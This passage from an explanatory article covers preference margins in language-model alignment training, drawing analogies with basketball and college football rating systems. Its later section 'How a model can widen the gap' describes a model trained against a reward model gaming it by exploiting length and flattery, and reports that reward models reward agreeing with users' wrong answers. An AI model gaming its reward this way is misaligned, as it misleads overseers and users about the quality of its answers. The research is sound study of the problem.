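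Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found a point beyond which a larger gap hurts. They sampled 200 responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and picked seven: the lowest, the highest, and those nearest the mean and one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings. The best rejected response was usually the one two standard deviations below the mean, not the lowest. With the chosen response two standard deviations above the mean, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached an adjusted win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about three points more than with the usual pairing of highest and lowest. The win rate was only 34.6% when the rejected response was one standard deviation below the chosen one.

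The two studies may be compatible. Pan and colleagues had only a small pool of responses per prompt, and the worst of a few is usually an ordinary bad answer. In a bell curve, the lowest of five samples averages about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 200 about 2.7. Xiao and colleagues recommend using the worst of five random samples as the rejected response, however many samples the chosen response is picked from. Pairing the highest with the lowest also gave the lowest training loss, which suggests that the model could tell the two responses apart without learning much about good answers.

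In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) provide less support for the other half of the hypothesis, that better chosen responses keep helping. They paired responses from seven Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, always treating the larger model's response as the chosen one, and trained the same version of Tülu 3 on each of the 21 datasets. Average performance on 11 benchmarks rose with the average gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Once the chosen responses were about as good as the model's own, improving them further made little difference. Pairs from two small models, with an average chosen rating of 3.98, raised the benchmark average from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on Tülu 3's own preference data, with a chosen rating of 4.44, gave an average of 63.0.

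In a simpler test, Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer responses with three bold headings to responses with two. The model's average rose from 5.9 headings to 81.1, although imitating the preferred responses would have lowered it. A gap of one heading was enough to train the model to add more headings.

Both teams started from the same model, so its ability can't explain why they disagree about chosen responses. Perhaps many of Pan and colleagues' poorer chosen responses were worse than the model's own. Geng and colleagues also saw smaller gains from such responses.

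In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on programming problems. Every chosen response passed the tests and every rejected response failed at least one. Every pair therefore had the same gap on a pass-or-fail scale, but the source of the failed programs still affected the results. For a 14-billion-parameter model, replacing its own failed programs with those of a 1-billion-parameter model raised the success rate from 59.7% to 63.3%.

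Cai and colleagues suggest that a model's own failures are often near misses that share most features with the correct program. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, a program that returns the smallest differs in the operation that matters. A program that returns the largest number but never anything below zero gets that operation right, so comparing it with the correct program teaches the model less about that operation. Using gibberish of the same length as the rejected response added little beyond further training on the chosen responses. An obvious failure can therefore still be useful if it is an attempt at the task.

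### Why selecting pairs by gap gives conflicting results

Developers more often have to select from existing pairs, where both responses vary at once. Large gaps work better in some of these experiments and small gaps in others, partly because the gap means different things in different experiments.

Label noise is a reason to prefer pairs with large rating gaps, because raters mislabel them less often. Suppose a rater's error in judging the gap is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The rater then picks the wrong response 31% of the time when the true gap is 0.5, 2.3% when it is 2, and 0.1% when it is 3. Label noise is therefore a good reason to avoid near-ties, but a weak reason to prefer a very large gap to a large one.

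Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, tested selecting training pairs by their reward gap on three datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and UltraFeedback. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 2,000 pairs at a time. One measure of the gap came from a Skywork reward model, and another from the implied reward differences of a small model briefly trained with DPO. A negative gap means the response labelled as rejected scored higher than the chosen one. The table gives win rates as judged by GPT-4.

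| Pairs used for training | Summaries | Dialogues | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gaps, reward model | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Gaps near zero, reward model | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Most negative gaps, reward model | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Largest gaps, small DPO model | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Both measures combined | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| All pairs | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

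For each scorer, choosing the pairs with the largest gaps did worse than random selection on one dataset. Combining the two scorers avoided this, because a pair needed a good gap on both measures to rank highly. Much of the benefit of a large gap here is that a second judge has confirmed the label. The experiment has no group of moderate positive gaps, so it can't show whether the largest gaps work better than moderate ones.

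Noisy labels don't always do much harm. Geng and colleagues assumed that the larger model's response was better, but GPT-4o disagreed in about a fifth of pairs. Relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o's judgments slightly lowered the benchmark average, from 63.4 to 62.9.

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute the harm from difficult pairs to limited model capacity. To measure difficulty, they trained models on half of the data and computed the DPO loss on the other half. A high loss means the model still ranks a pair wrongly, or only barely correctly, after training on similar data. Dropping the hardest pairs improved results for all four models they tried. The best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one, as expected if larger models can learn finer distinctions.

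A Mistral model trained on the easiest half of UltraFeedback had an adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 27.1%, compared with 15.1% for DPO on all pairs. For a Llama model, the rates were 24.9% and 18.2%. Gao and colleagues took the figures for DPO on all pairs from an earlier paper, so set-up may account for some of the difference.

To rule out label noise, they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, which didn't help. That is good evidence that most of those labels weren't backwards. But if raters had chosen almost at random between two similar responses, about half the labels would be wrong before the reversal and half after it. So the result doesn't rule out the noise that near-ties produce.

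Other researchers had reported gains from selecting small gaps, as measured by the model's own scores. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, show that this advice can conflict with selecting large gaps from a reward model, and they combine the two:

score = |reward model's gap| − |trained model's own reward difference|

Pairs score highest when the reward model separates them clearly but the model in training does not yet. This resembles comparing a margin with the expected margin. Huang and colleagues selected the top 40% of pairs, about 24,000, for two models. Selecting by this score beat random selection by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard. Selecting by either part of the score alone also beat random selection, but by less.

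Using absolute values protects against some bad labels. In one pair, the reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 higher than the right one, and the language model scored the right answer 5.5 higher. Subtracting the signed gaps would give 11.7, about seven times the average, and rank this mislabelled pair near the top. The combined score subtracts their absolute values instead and gives 0.7, below the average of 1.3.

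Much of the apparent conflict over small gaps comes from when they were measured. Huang and colleagues measured the model's own reward differences before preference training, when a small difference can mean that the model has not yet learned the distinction. Gao and colleagues measured them after training on other pairs. A pair that a model still can't rank by then is more likely to be ambiguous, mislabelled or too hard.

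Raising the minimum gap also leaves less data. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) tries minimum gaps from one to five points on a scoring rubric. As the minimum rises, the number of pairs falls from 148,764 to 1,815, and the number of training updates falls too. The share of chosen responses that come from a stronger teacher model is about 30% at the two lowest settings and 35% to 38% at the others. A better or worse result at a high minimum therefore can't be attributed to the gap alone.

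No single cut-off suits every dataset. *ξ-DPO* (2026) reduces the influence of pairs that the model already separates by more than a margin ξ, and sets ξ from the spread of gaps in the data. On a dataset with small gaps, setting ξ so high that 99.9% of pairs fell below it made the model repeat itself and sharply reduced its scores. On a dataset with large gaps, setting ξ so that 95% of pairs fell below it was too low. The same percentage can also give very different values of ξ, because gaps are more spread out in some datasets than in others.

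## Making margins comparable across games and raters

The scale of rating gaps varies between datasets, and also between raters and prompts within a dataset. Most ways of weighting preference pairs don't adjust for this, so every "much better" counts as the same amount of evidence. Basketball analysts have a similar problem, because a 10-point lead means more in some games than in others.

### Pace and efficiency

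Silver Bulletin compares a fast-playing team that should beat an average opponent 90–80 with a slow team that should win 65–55. Both are 10-point favourites, but the fast team will win less often because margins vary more when teams score more. If the margin has a standard deviation of 11 points when the two teams score 145 in total, and its variance grows in proportion to the total, the standard deviation is 11.9 points for the fast team and 10.0 for the slow team. The fast team then has an 80% chance of winning and the slow team 84%. The fast team would have to be a 12-point favourite to reach 84%.

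COOPER equates one basketball point with 28.5 Elo points in men's games and 25 in women's, adjusting both rates slightly for the expected total score. On the standard Elo curve, a 10-point favourite would win 84% of men's games and 81% of women's. Silver Bulletin suggests that the women's rate is lower because lopsided games are more common. COOPER measures pace by the total points in a team's games because possession counts exist only for recent seasons.

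Pomeroy's KenPom ratings instead use efficiency, the points a team scores or allows per 100 possessions. Until Pomeroy revised the method before the 2014 season, he adjusted a team's offensive efficiency in each game by multiplying it by the national average and dividing by the opponent's adjusted defensive efficiency. A team that scores 77 points on 70 possessions has a raw efficiency of 110. If the national average is 100 and the opponent's adjusted defensive efficiency is 95, the adjusted figure is 115.8.

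Pace still matters when margins are measured per possession. If possessions are independent, the better team's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of possessions, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root. In a faster game, the same lead therefore means less if it is measured in total points and more if it is measured per possession. Silver Bulletin compares a team that outscores opponents by 0.20 points per possession over 70 possessions with a team that outscores them by 0.19 over 80. Their expected margins are 14.0 and 15.2 points. With a standard deviation of 11 points at 70 possessions, both have about a 90% chance of winning.

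### Home court, travel and position bias

COOPER also adjusts for where a game takes place. It estimates each team's home advantage from the gap between its home results and COOPER's projections. Purdue's is about 2 points larger than average. The visitors' travel adds 5 × m^(1/3) Elo points, where m is the distance in miles. A 125-mile trip is worth 25 Elo points, or 0.9 points on the scoreboard, and a 1,000-mile trip is worth twice that. Silver Bulletin found that travel mattered much more up to the 1980s, so a correction can become outdated.

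Pomeroy's earlier method accounted for home advantage by raising the home team's offensive efficiency and the visitors' defensive efficiency (the points they allow) by 1.4%, and lowering the other two figures by the same percentage. For two average teams, this gives the home team a 5.6-point advantage per 100 possessions, which is 3.9 points in a 70-possession game and 4.5 in an 80-possession game.

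Position bias is the closest equivalent to home advantage in preference data. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. This gives the second position a Bradley-Terry advantage of ln(41.6/36.5), or 0.13. That is about 23 Elo points, or less than one point in men's basketball at COOPER's conversion rate.

Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may have favoured the response they read last, or that stronger models may have supplied more of the second responses. The separate helpfulness ratings have a similar skew, with the second response rated higher in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%. Either explanation could affect both kinds of rating, so the similar skew doesn't settle which is right.

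Annotators found the second response slightly better in 18.5% of tasks and the first slightly better in 14.8%. The split was much closer to even for the two stronger labels combined, at 23.1% for the second response and 21.7% for the first. If better models had written the second responses, the skew should have been at least as large among strong preferences. It seems more likely that annotators tended to choose the second response when the two were close, although these figures don't rule out some difference in quality.

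A developer could estimate the advantage of the second position, h, and predict the second response's chance of winning as σ(r(second) − r(first) + h). The h term, rather than the rewards, would then account for the skew. But if stronger models wrote more of the second responses, this correction would hide part of their real advantage. Showing pairs in random order avoids the problem and is easy to arrange.

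### Prompts with different amounts of noise

The quality of responses varies much more on some prompts than on others. Wide variation is no reason to shrink the rating gaps, because the differences are real. A fast pace in a game corresponds instead to noisy rater judgments on a prompt, perhaps because the request is unclear.

Khorasani and colleagues give each prompt a noise scale q, so that the chance of preferring A to B is σ((r(A) − r(B))/q). They combine q with a margin m from the rater's stated preference in two ways:

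advantage-only loss = −log σ(Δr/q − m)

whole-residual loss = −log σ((Δr − m)/q)

If m = 2 and q = 2, the advantage-only loss needs a reward difference Δr of more than 4 for the expression in brackets to be positive. The whole-residual loss still needs only more than 2, but it penalises a shortfall less steeply. The advantage-only loss suits raters who judge a gap relative to the noise on that prompt, and the whole-residual loss suits raters who use a fixed scale.

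Estimating q is difficult because most prompts have only one pair of responses. Choices alone can't determine it, since doubling both the rewards and q leaves every probability unchanged. Known margins can help, but only with several comparisons whose margins aren't additive. Suppose A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1 and A beats C by 2. Fixed bonuses of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C would account for all three margins, so q could still take any value. If A beat C by 3 instead, no set of bonuses would fit, and the mismatch would determine q, provided the model's scores for the comparisons were known.

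Khorasani and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict q from the prompt. They divided the prompts into five groups and trained five preliminary models, each on four of the groups. Each model calculated reward differences for the group it hadn't seen, and the network learned the scale from how far these differences were above or below the stated margins. They limited q to between ½ and 2.

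They also divided each response's implied reward by its length. DPO sums log-probability ratios over all tokens, so longer responses can build up larger differences, much as teams with more possessions can build larger leads. The table gives win rates against DPO on 800 HelpSteer3 prompts for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, as judged by a Skywork reward model. The versions with a prompt scale use the whole-residual loss.

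| Training loss | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| Margins from stated strength | 54.8% |
| With prompt scale | 55.8% |
| With length normalisation | 56.6% |
| With both | 65.3% |

The two changes add 1.1 and 1.8 points separately but 10.6 together. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, in a simplified case, differences in how much response length varies can distort the fitted scale. Length normalisation may therefore be what makes the scale useful. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as judge, the combined version also beat GPT-4-Turbo's answers in 21.6% of comparisons, against 17.8% without the prompt scale. Each model was trained only once, so such a large joint effect needs repeating.

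### Generous and cautious raters

Raters can agree on which response is better in every pair and still give the pairs different weights. Suppose a generous rater and a cautious one judge the same four pairs, and the developer uses their labels (1, 2 or 3) as weights in the scaled loss. Standardising divides each label by the rater's average, which is 2.5 for the generous rater and 1.25 for the cautious one.

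| Pair | Generous rater | Cautious rater | Generous, standardised | Cautious, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Before standardising, the generous rater has twice as much influence. If half the raters on pairs like pair 2 were like the generous one and preferred A, and half were like the cautious one and preferred B, the scaled loss would predict a 75% preference for A. Standardising lowers that to 60%, but it can't remove the rest of the difference because the cautious rater gave the same label to three pairs that the generous rater distinguished.

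Standardising also discards real differences when raters see different pairs. A rater who gets four obvious choices and marks each "much better" receives the same weights as one who gets four near-ties and marks each "slightly better". The same can happen with groups of raters. In HelpSteer3-Preference, standardising by vendor would remove the difference between the multilingual judgments and the rest, even if the prompts caused that difference.

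A developer can limit the damage by correcting each rater only as far as the data justify. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tried this on PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses from 0 to 100. Raj fitted a line for each of 1,394 raters,

rating = slope × reward model's score + offset

and moved each slope and offset towards the average for all raters. The rater's own estimate gets a weight of V/(V + S), where V is the true variance between raters and S is the sampling variance of the estimate. If the two are equal, the estimate moves halfway to the average.

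| Correction | Error on unseen ratings (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| One line for all raters | 25.52 |
| Separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines moved towards the average | 23.33 |

Moving each rater's line towards the average beat using a common line once there were five ratings per rater, whereas separate lines needed 20 to match the common line. With about three ratings per rater, even Raj's method did worse than a common line. It also made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters, and Raj recommends checking whether raters with unusual views are among them.

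Correcting the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.5%, and correcting the slopes as well brought the reduction to 8.6%. The benefit for rating gaps is probably much smaller than 8.6%, because the offset cancels when a developer subtracts one of a rater's scores from another, leaving only the slope to correct. Raj's correction also left the share of pairs ranked correctly at 68.3%, because a line with a positive slope doesn't change which response scores higher. On MultiPref, where raters choose between categories, the correction reduced the error by only 0.5%, although Raj's formula had forecast 18%.

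### Asking which preference is stronger

Another option is to avoid the need for a common scale. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) propose showing a rater two preference pairs and asking which preference is stronger. Two raters can give the same answer even if one would call both preferences strong and the other would call both slight.

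For each answer, training uses the loss

loss = −log σ(Δr(stronger pair) − m)

where m is the model's current reward difference for the weaker pair, limited to between 0 and 10. Training treats m as a fixed number, since the model could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Like any margin loss, it sets no upper limit on the stronger pair's reward difference.

Chittepu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which preferences to compare with each other. Random sampling pairs preferences at random, so strong preferences are more often the stronger one in a pair. Iterative sampling pairs every preference with the same number of weaker ones. In the main experiment, they derived the results of these comparisons from UltraFeedback's existing scores, using two comparisons for each original preference. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO-style losses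 and used UltraRM to measure win rates against DPO. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are adjusted for response length.

| Method | Accuracy on test pairs | RewardBench | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2 | 75.5 | – | 11.7 |
| Margins from scores | 71.9 | 77.5 | 61.3 | 12.4 |
| Scaled by scores | 72.1 | 77.1 | 53.7 | 11.0 |
| Stronger preference, random | 71.1 | 78.9 | 62.4 | 14.2 |
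| Stronger preference, iterative | 80.0 | 76.7 | 57.8 | 12.3 |

Random sampling gave the best text and the highest RewardBench score, even though the other methods that use strength had access to the scores themselves. Iterative sampling gave much higher accuracy on the test pairs, but the answers about strength don't explain this, because accuracy rose slightly when Chittepu and colleagues replaced those answers with coin flips.

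They then asked GPT-4.1 to make the comparisons for a sample of 5,000 preferences. Excluding ties, its choices matched the order implied by UltraFeedback's scores 75.4% of the time. The win rate against DPO was 62.2% for random sampling and 56.9% for margins from scores. The two methods were about equal on RewardBench, and their difference on AlpacaEval 2 was within the margin of error. People made none of these comparisons, so it is unknown whether human raters would find them easier or more consistent than a rating scale. Each comparison requires reading up to two prompts and four responses.

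Extra training may explain some of the advantage on small datasets. With 7,500 preferences and one random comparison for each, the win rate was 57%, below the 60% for margins from scores. Using four comparisons for each preference raised it to 77%, but also quadrupled the number of training examples. Chittepu and colleagues gave the other methods extra training only on the full dataset, where none of them caught up.

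### Response times and the model's own confidence

Raters may also answer faster when their preference is strong, so response times could replace asking them about strength. But some raters are faster than others. If one rater takes 10 and 20 seconds on two pairs and another takes 30 and 60, pooling the times would make both of the slower rater's preferences look weak.

ResponseRank, which Kaufmann and colleagues also tested with stated strength, avoids this by ranking times only within groups such as one rater's answers. Suppose a rater answers one pair faster than another. If the model's reward differences for these pairs are s₁ and s₂, the probability it gives to the observed order is

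[e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1)] × [e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)]

The 1 represents an imaginary pair with no difference, which should rank below every real preference. Training makes the observed order more probable, so it pushes both differences above zero and s₁ above s₂. With only one pair, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

In simulations where groups differed in speed, ResponseRank matched a Bradley-Terry model's results with 61% to 83% of the data. Pooling the times from all groups removed most of the benefit. ResponseRank did poorly on MultiPref's real response times. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this is because MultiPref's annotators also had to rate the strength of their preferences, judge several qualities and justify their choices, all of which affected the recorded time. A fairer test would time only the choice.

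Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, take the margin from the reward model itself. Their Act-Adaptive Margin relies on the model's ability to generate text:

margin = log π(chosen) − log π(rejected)

Here π is the probability that the reward model, when used as a language model, gives to each response. The margin is largest when the chosen response is already much more likely than the rejected one. In tests on role-play dialogue, agreement with human labels averaged 55.8% for a Bradley-Terry model and about 63% with the margin. It reached 67.5% when training also preserved the model's ability to write dialogue. The Bradley-Terry model was barely better than chance, so a stronger baseline might leave less room for improvement. The formula adds up log-probabilities over every token, so a long rejected response tends to get a large margin whatever its quality, unless the developer divides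 by length.

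## Running up the score

A team that knows how its rating works can widen a margin on purpose, whereas pace, travel and a rater's generosity change margins without anyone intending to change a rating. If the rating rises with the margin, a coach with a 25-point lead has a reason to leave the starters in and keep attacking. The margin then partly measures how much the coach cares about the rating.

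The strength of this incentive depends on how much one more point raises a team's rating. An extra point adds nothing in a winner-only rating, and under a logarithm each point adds less than the one before. Subtracting the expected margin doesn't remove the incentive. COOPER sets the expected margin before the game, so every extra point raises the error (actual minus expected margin) by one, even for a team that was a 30-point favourite.

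### The Bowl Championship Series drops margins

From 1998, the Bowl Championship Series (BCS), an alliance of major college football conferences, used a formula to choose the two teams for the national title game. The formula combined two polls with computer ratings, strength of schedule and each team's record. On June 25, 2002, the BCS removed score margins from the computer ratings so that teams would have no reason to run up the score. *BCS Makes a Few Tweaks to Its Formula* (Rosenblatt, 2002) reports that David Rothman and Herman Matthews refused to take margins out of their ratings and left, and that the number of computer ratings fell from eight to seven.

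The previous season, Oregon had ranked second or third in the four computer ratings that ignored margins and between sixth and eighth in the four that used them. It was second in both polls but fourth in the final BCS standings, so Nebraska played for the title instead. Mike Tranghese, the BCS coordinator, recalled that Oregon had won about half a dozen games by less than a touchdown. The ratings that used margins had therefore penalized Oregon for winning narrowly, which is a different problem from rewarding a team for running up the score. UPI reported that the BCS was responding to mounting criticism of its selections, so sportsmanship may not have been its only motive.

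Jeff Sagarin, who stayed with the BCS and supplied ratings that ignored scores, objected to the rule. "You're throwing away information," he says in the Associated Press article *Throw Out The Scores?* (2010). That season Sagarin and another BCS ranker, Kenneth Massey, each published two ratings, the one the BCS required and one that used scores. The table shows where two teams ranked in one week.

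| Team | Sagarin, with scores | Sagarin, without | Massey, with scores | Massey, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auburn | 15 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Boise State | 5 | 13 | 3 | 7 |

Auburn had won several close games against strong opponents, while Boise State usually beat weak ones easily. A heavy favourite gains little from a win if the rating ignores the margin, and Sagarin argued that a team with Boise State's schedule could go undefeated and still not rise past a certain point.

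Bill Hancock, the executive director of the BCS, didn't dispute that the rule discarded information, but he said the commissioners had decided that "the price was too high in terms of sportsmanship". Massey agreed that a fuller rating would include scores but thought the rule was fair, because the BCS was looking for the teams that most deserved to play for the title. In Grantland's 2012 article *College Football's War on Math*, the statistician Hal Stern said the BCS had set up the computers as a "fall guy" for unpopular results. He wanted officials to agree on how much an undefeated record, a hard schedule and large margins should count, and then leave the statisticians alone.

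### Whether voters rewarded big wins

Margins could still influence the standings through the polls, which made up two thirds of a team's BCS average by 2010. Coaches thought margins swayed voters. After Texas beat Tulane 49–0 in 2002 and moved up to second in the media poll, Texas coach Mack Brown said the team would have dropped in the rankings if it had won 7–6.

Logan (2007), in *Whoa, Nellie! Empirical Tests of College Football's Conventional Wisdom*, tested this belief on more than 6,000 games played by 25 leading teams from 1980 to 2004. Logan measured how a team's points in the Associated Press poll changed after each game. Winning by more than 17 points had no statistically detectable benefit over an ordinary win, but teams that lost by more than 17 lost about 20% more poll points than after an ordinary loss. Logan did find a benefit from big wins after allowing for differences between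 teams and seasons, but not when using the actual margin instead of the 17-point cut-off.

The sample may hide some of the effect, because these teams were often near the top of the poll, with little room to rise, and voters may have expected many of the big wins. But *Voter Bias in the Associated Press College Football Poll*, a study of the individual ballots of 65 voters in 2007, also suggests that voters reacted mainly to defeats. They gave too much weight to a team's number of losses and to whether it had lost the week before. Coaches may have gained little by running up scores, but if they believe that voters reward big wins, they have the same incentive to do it whether or not they are right.

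### A capped margin and an uncapped one

The NCAA faced the same choice in 2018, when it introduced the NET to help select teams for the national basketball tournament. Its developers tuned the model to predict late-season games, then capped the winning margin at 10 points to avoid encouraging teams to run up the score, according to a copy of the announcement in The HRR's *NCAA announces new metric*. The NET also included an uncapped measure, net efficiency, which is the difference between the points a team scores and allows per possession.

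The efficiency measure restored most of the incentive to run up the score. If a team adds 10 points to an already safe lead in a 70-possession game, its capped margin doesn't change, but its efficiency for that game rises by 14.3 points per 100 possessions. That adds about 0.46 to its average over a 31-game season. Sports Illustrated's *How Efficiency Margin Is Impacting Team Résumés Under the NCAA's NET Rankings* (2019) reports that Will Wade, who coached Louisiana State, said this was why his team wanted to "pour it on". North Carolina State, which had beaten eight very weak opponents by large margins, was 26th in the NET but 112th under the old formula.

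Other coaches saw no reason to change. Villanova's Jay Wright said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meet the NET* that teams try to be efficient anyway because they want to win. That is true while the result is in doubt, but once a win is safe, a coach has good reasons to rest the starters, and an uncapped rating discourages that.

In 2020 the NCAA removed the capped margin and both winning percentages from the NET ratings. It kept a measure based on results and began adjusting efficiency for opponent and location. CBS Sports' *The NCAA overhauls the NET ratings used to build the March Madness* notes that efficiency is an uncapped margin per possession, and reports that after the change it counted for considerably more than the results measure. The adjustment gives a team less credit for outscoring weak opponents, which reduces the benefit of scheduling them, but each extra basket against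 them still helps.

The NCAA denies that running up the score helps. McGuire (2025), in *How do NET rankings work in NCAA tournament selection?*, says that scoring margin is not a factor and that "efficiency is what matters". This is unconvincing, because multiplying net efficiency by the number of possessions gives the margin. However, the NCAA keeps the full formula secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it reduces the effect of very large values.

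McGuire also lists two kinds of rating that the men's committee consults. Wins Above Bubble and Strength of Record measure what a team has achieved, while KenPom and Torvik's ratings predict how well it will play. If nobody uses a predictive rating to hand out places, it can include every informative point, because teams gain nothing by changing it. Once a committee uses the rating for selection, the same formula gives teams an incentive to run up the score. Sagarin kept the two purposes apart by publishing one rating for the BCS and a different one as the best estimate of strength.

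An incentive to run up the score doesn't always make margins less informative. If every team played hard to the end, garbage time would show more about the teams than it does now. But some coaches would play on and others wouldn't, so the rating would mix a coach's willingness to run up the score with the team's strength.

### How a model can widen the gap

Changing the loss doesn't change the responses in a fixed set of preference pairs. Running up the score becomes a risk when a language model produces new responses and is trained on a judge's scores for them. In PPO, the reward works like an uncapped margin, since an answer that is already good gets a higher reward if its score rises further. The model can exploit this without intending to, because training makes it more likely to produce whatever features go with high scores.

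A feature can distort training even if it affects only the size of the rating gap. Suppose long and short answers each win half of their comparisons, but raters say "much better" when the long answer wins and "slightly better" when the short one does. If the scaled loss gives these ratings weights of 3 and 1, the reward model will predict a 75% preference for the long answer. A language model trained on that reward would learn to write longer answers, even though people don't prefer them.

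In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on the size of score gaps in finished reward models. To isolate length, they averaged the difference between the model's internal activations for wordy and concise versions of correct answers. This average gives a direction, and they removed the activations' component along that direction before the model computed its score. They did the same for an answer's position in a list and for expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not entirely sure". The table shows the average score gap between better and worse responses on RewardBench 2 for one Skywork reward model.

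| Component removed | Average gap |
|---|---|
| None | 3.65 |
| Length | 3.52 |
| Position | 3.52 |
| Uncertainty | 3.03 |
| All three | 2.95 |

Removing the uncertainty component shrank the gap by 17% but changed the accuracy of the three tested Skywork models by at most 0.6 percentage points, so much of the gap had little to do with ranking responses correctly. Some of the shrinkage may be a general compression of the scores, which would be harmless. The effect of length alone is small enough that the confidence intervals overlap.

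In Fein and colleagues' tests on school mathematics problems, length had a larger effect on which answer won, and the direction of the effect depended on the reward model. They had a language model expand correct answers from about 170 words to about 480. An older reward model preferred the correct answer to a wrong one 49.5% of the time when the correct answer was concise and 83.7% when it was wordy. For a newer reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, the figure fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. Its developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think such efforts overcorrected. A language model trained against the newer reward model could raise its score by writing shorter answers.

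Flattery is harder to remove. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models favoured agreeing with it in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they otherwise got right. Removing a single component couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems.

Fein and colleagues didn't train language models against these judges, so their results identify features a model could exploit but don't measure how much repeated training would exaggerate them. The problem could grow from round to round even if the judge stayed the same. Suppose a judge's gaps combine differences in quality, with a standard deviation of 2, and independent differences in style, with a standard deviation of 1. Style then accounts for 20% of the variance in gaps. If training makes the model's answers more consistent in quality, reducing that standard deviation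 to 1, style accounts for 50%. Selecting or weighting pairs by gap would then increasingly reward style. If the model's own scores also set the weights, the feedback described earlier would add to this effect.

### Raters who exaggerate

Raters can also run up the score by exaggerating their preferences to gain influence. Under the scaled loss, strong labels can let a minority outvote a majority. If four raters find response A slightly better and a fifth prefers B, the fifth can outvote them by labeling B "much better" when that label has a weight of 10. A developer can't tell from the label whether the rater feels strongly or has learned that strong labels count for more.

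Paid annotators usually have little stake in which response wins. The risk is greater on an open platform such as Tournesol, where volunteers compare YouTube videos to decide which ones it should recommend. Tournesol uses a model from Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*. If d is A's score minus B's, and r is the rater's answer, positive when it favours A, the probability of each answer is

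P(r) ∝ f(r) × e^(r × d)

Here f(r) is how often raters would give the answer r if the two options were equally good. If the only possible answers are −1 and 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model with scores on half the usual scale. Other choices of f allow graded answers. In every case, each comparison shifts d in proportion to the actual answer minus the expected answer, just as when predicting a score margin.

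Tournesol's raters compare two videos on a scale from −10 to 10, which Tournesol converts to −1 to 1. It assumes that all answers are equally likely when the videos are equally good. If video A scores d points higher than video B, the expected answer in A's favour is coth(d) − 1/d, where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent. This is 0.31 when d is 1, 0.67 when d is 3, and 0.90 when d is 10. If the model already scores A 3 points higher, an answer of 0.5 in A's favour reduces the difference, because it is below the expected 0.67.

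Fageot and colleagues prove that a stronger answer in A's favour always raises A's score. They consider this desirable, and note that it gives the options an incentive to win by as much as possible. It gives raters the same incentive to push the slider to the end. What the model adds is a limit on the damage. If answers can't exceed r_max in either direction, and the scores have a bell-curve prior with variance σ², one new or altered comparison can move the whole list of scores by a distance of at most

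4√2 × r_max × σ²

The limit exists because a bounded answer can push the scores with only limited force, while the prior pulls them back towards zero more strongly the further they move. Without a bound on answers, one sufficiently extreme comparison can move the scores any distance.

In practice, this bound barely limits Tournesol's scores. Tournesol's prior has a variance of 50, so the formula allows a movement of 283, even though a difference of 10 already predicts an answer close to the maximum. The bound also applies to each comparison separately, so a rater who makes many comparisons can have many times the effect.

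The limit on each rater comes from a later step, which Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022), in *Solidago*, describe. Tournesol fits separate scores for each rater, puts them on a common scale, and combines them by choosing the value m that minimises

m² / (2L) + Σ (rater's voting right × distance from m to rater's score)

The distance is smoothed and grows no faster than m moves away from the rater's score. A rater's voting right therefore limits their influence on m, however extreme their score, and adding or removing a rater at this step changes m by at most L times their voting right. Tournesol sets L to 0.1 and limits voting rights to 1, so the change is at most 10 points on its public scale from −100 to 100.

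This protection also reduces the influence of honest raters. A video that only one person has rated can't score above 0.1 before conversion, however good it is. In simulations by Hoang and colleagues, a larger L gave more accurate scores when most raters were trustworthy. The mathematical guarantee doesn't extend to a neural reward model because its shared parameters lack the single, stable optimum that the proof for each comparison requires. A developer could still apply the principle by limiting the total weight of each rater's labels.

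### What each remedy discards

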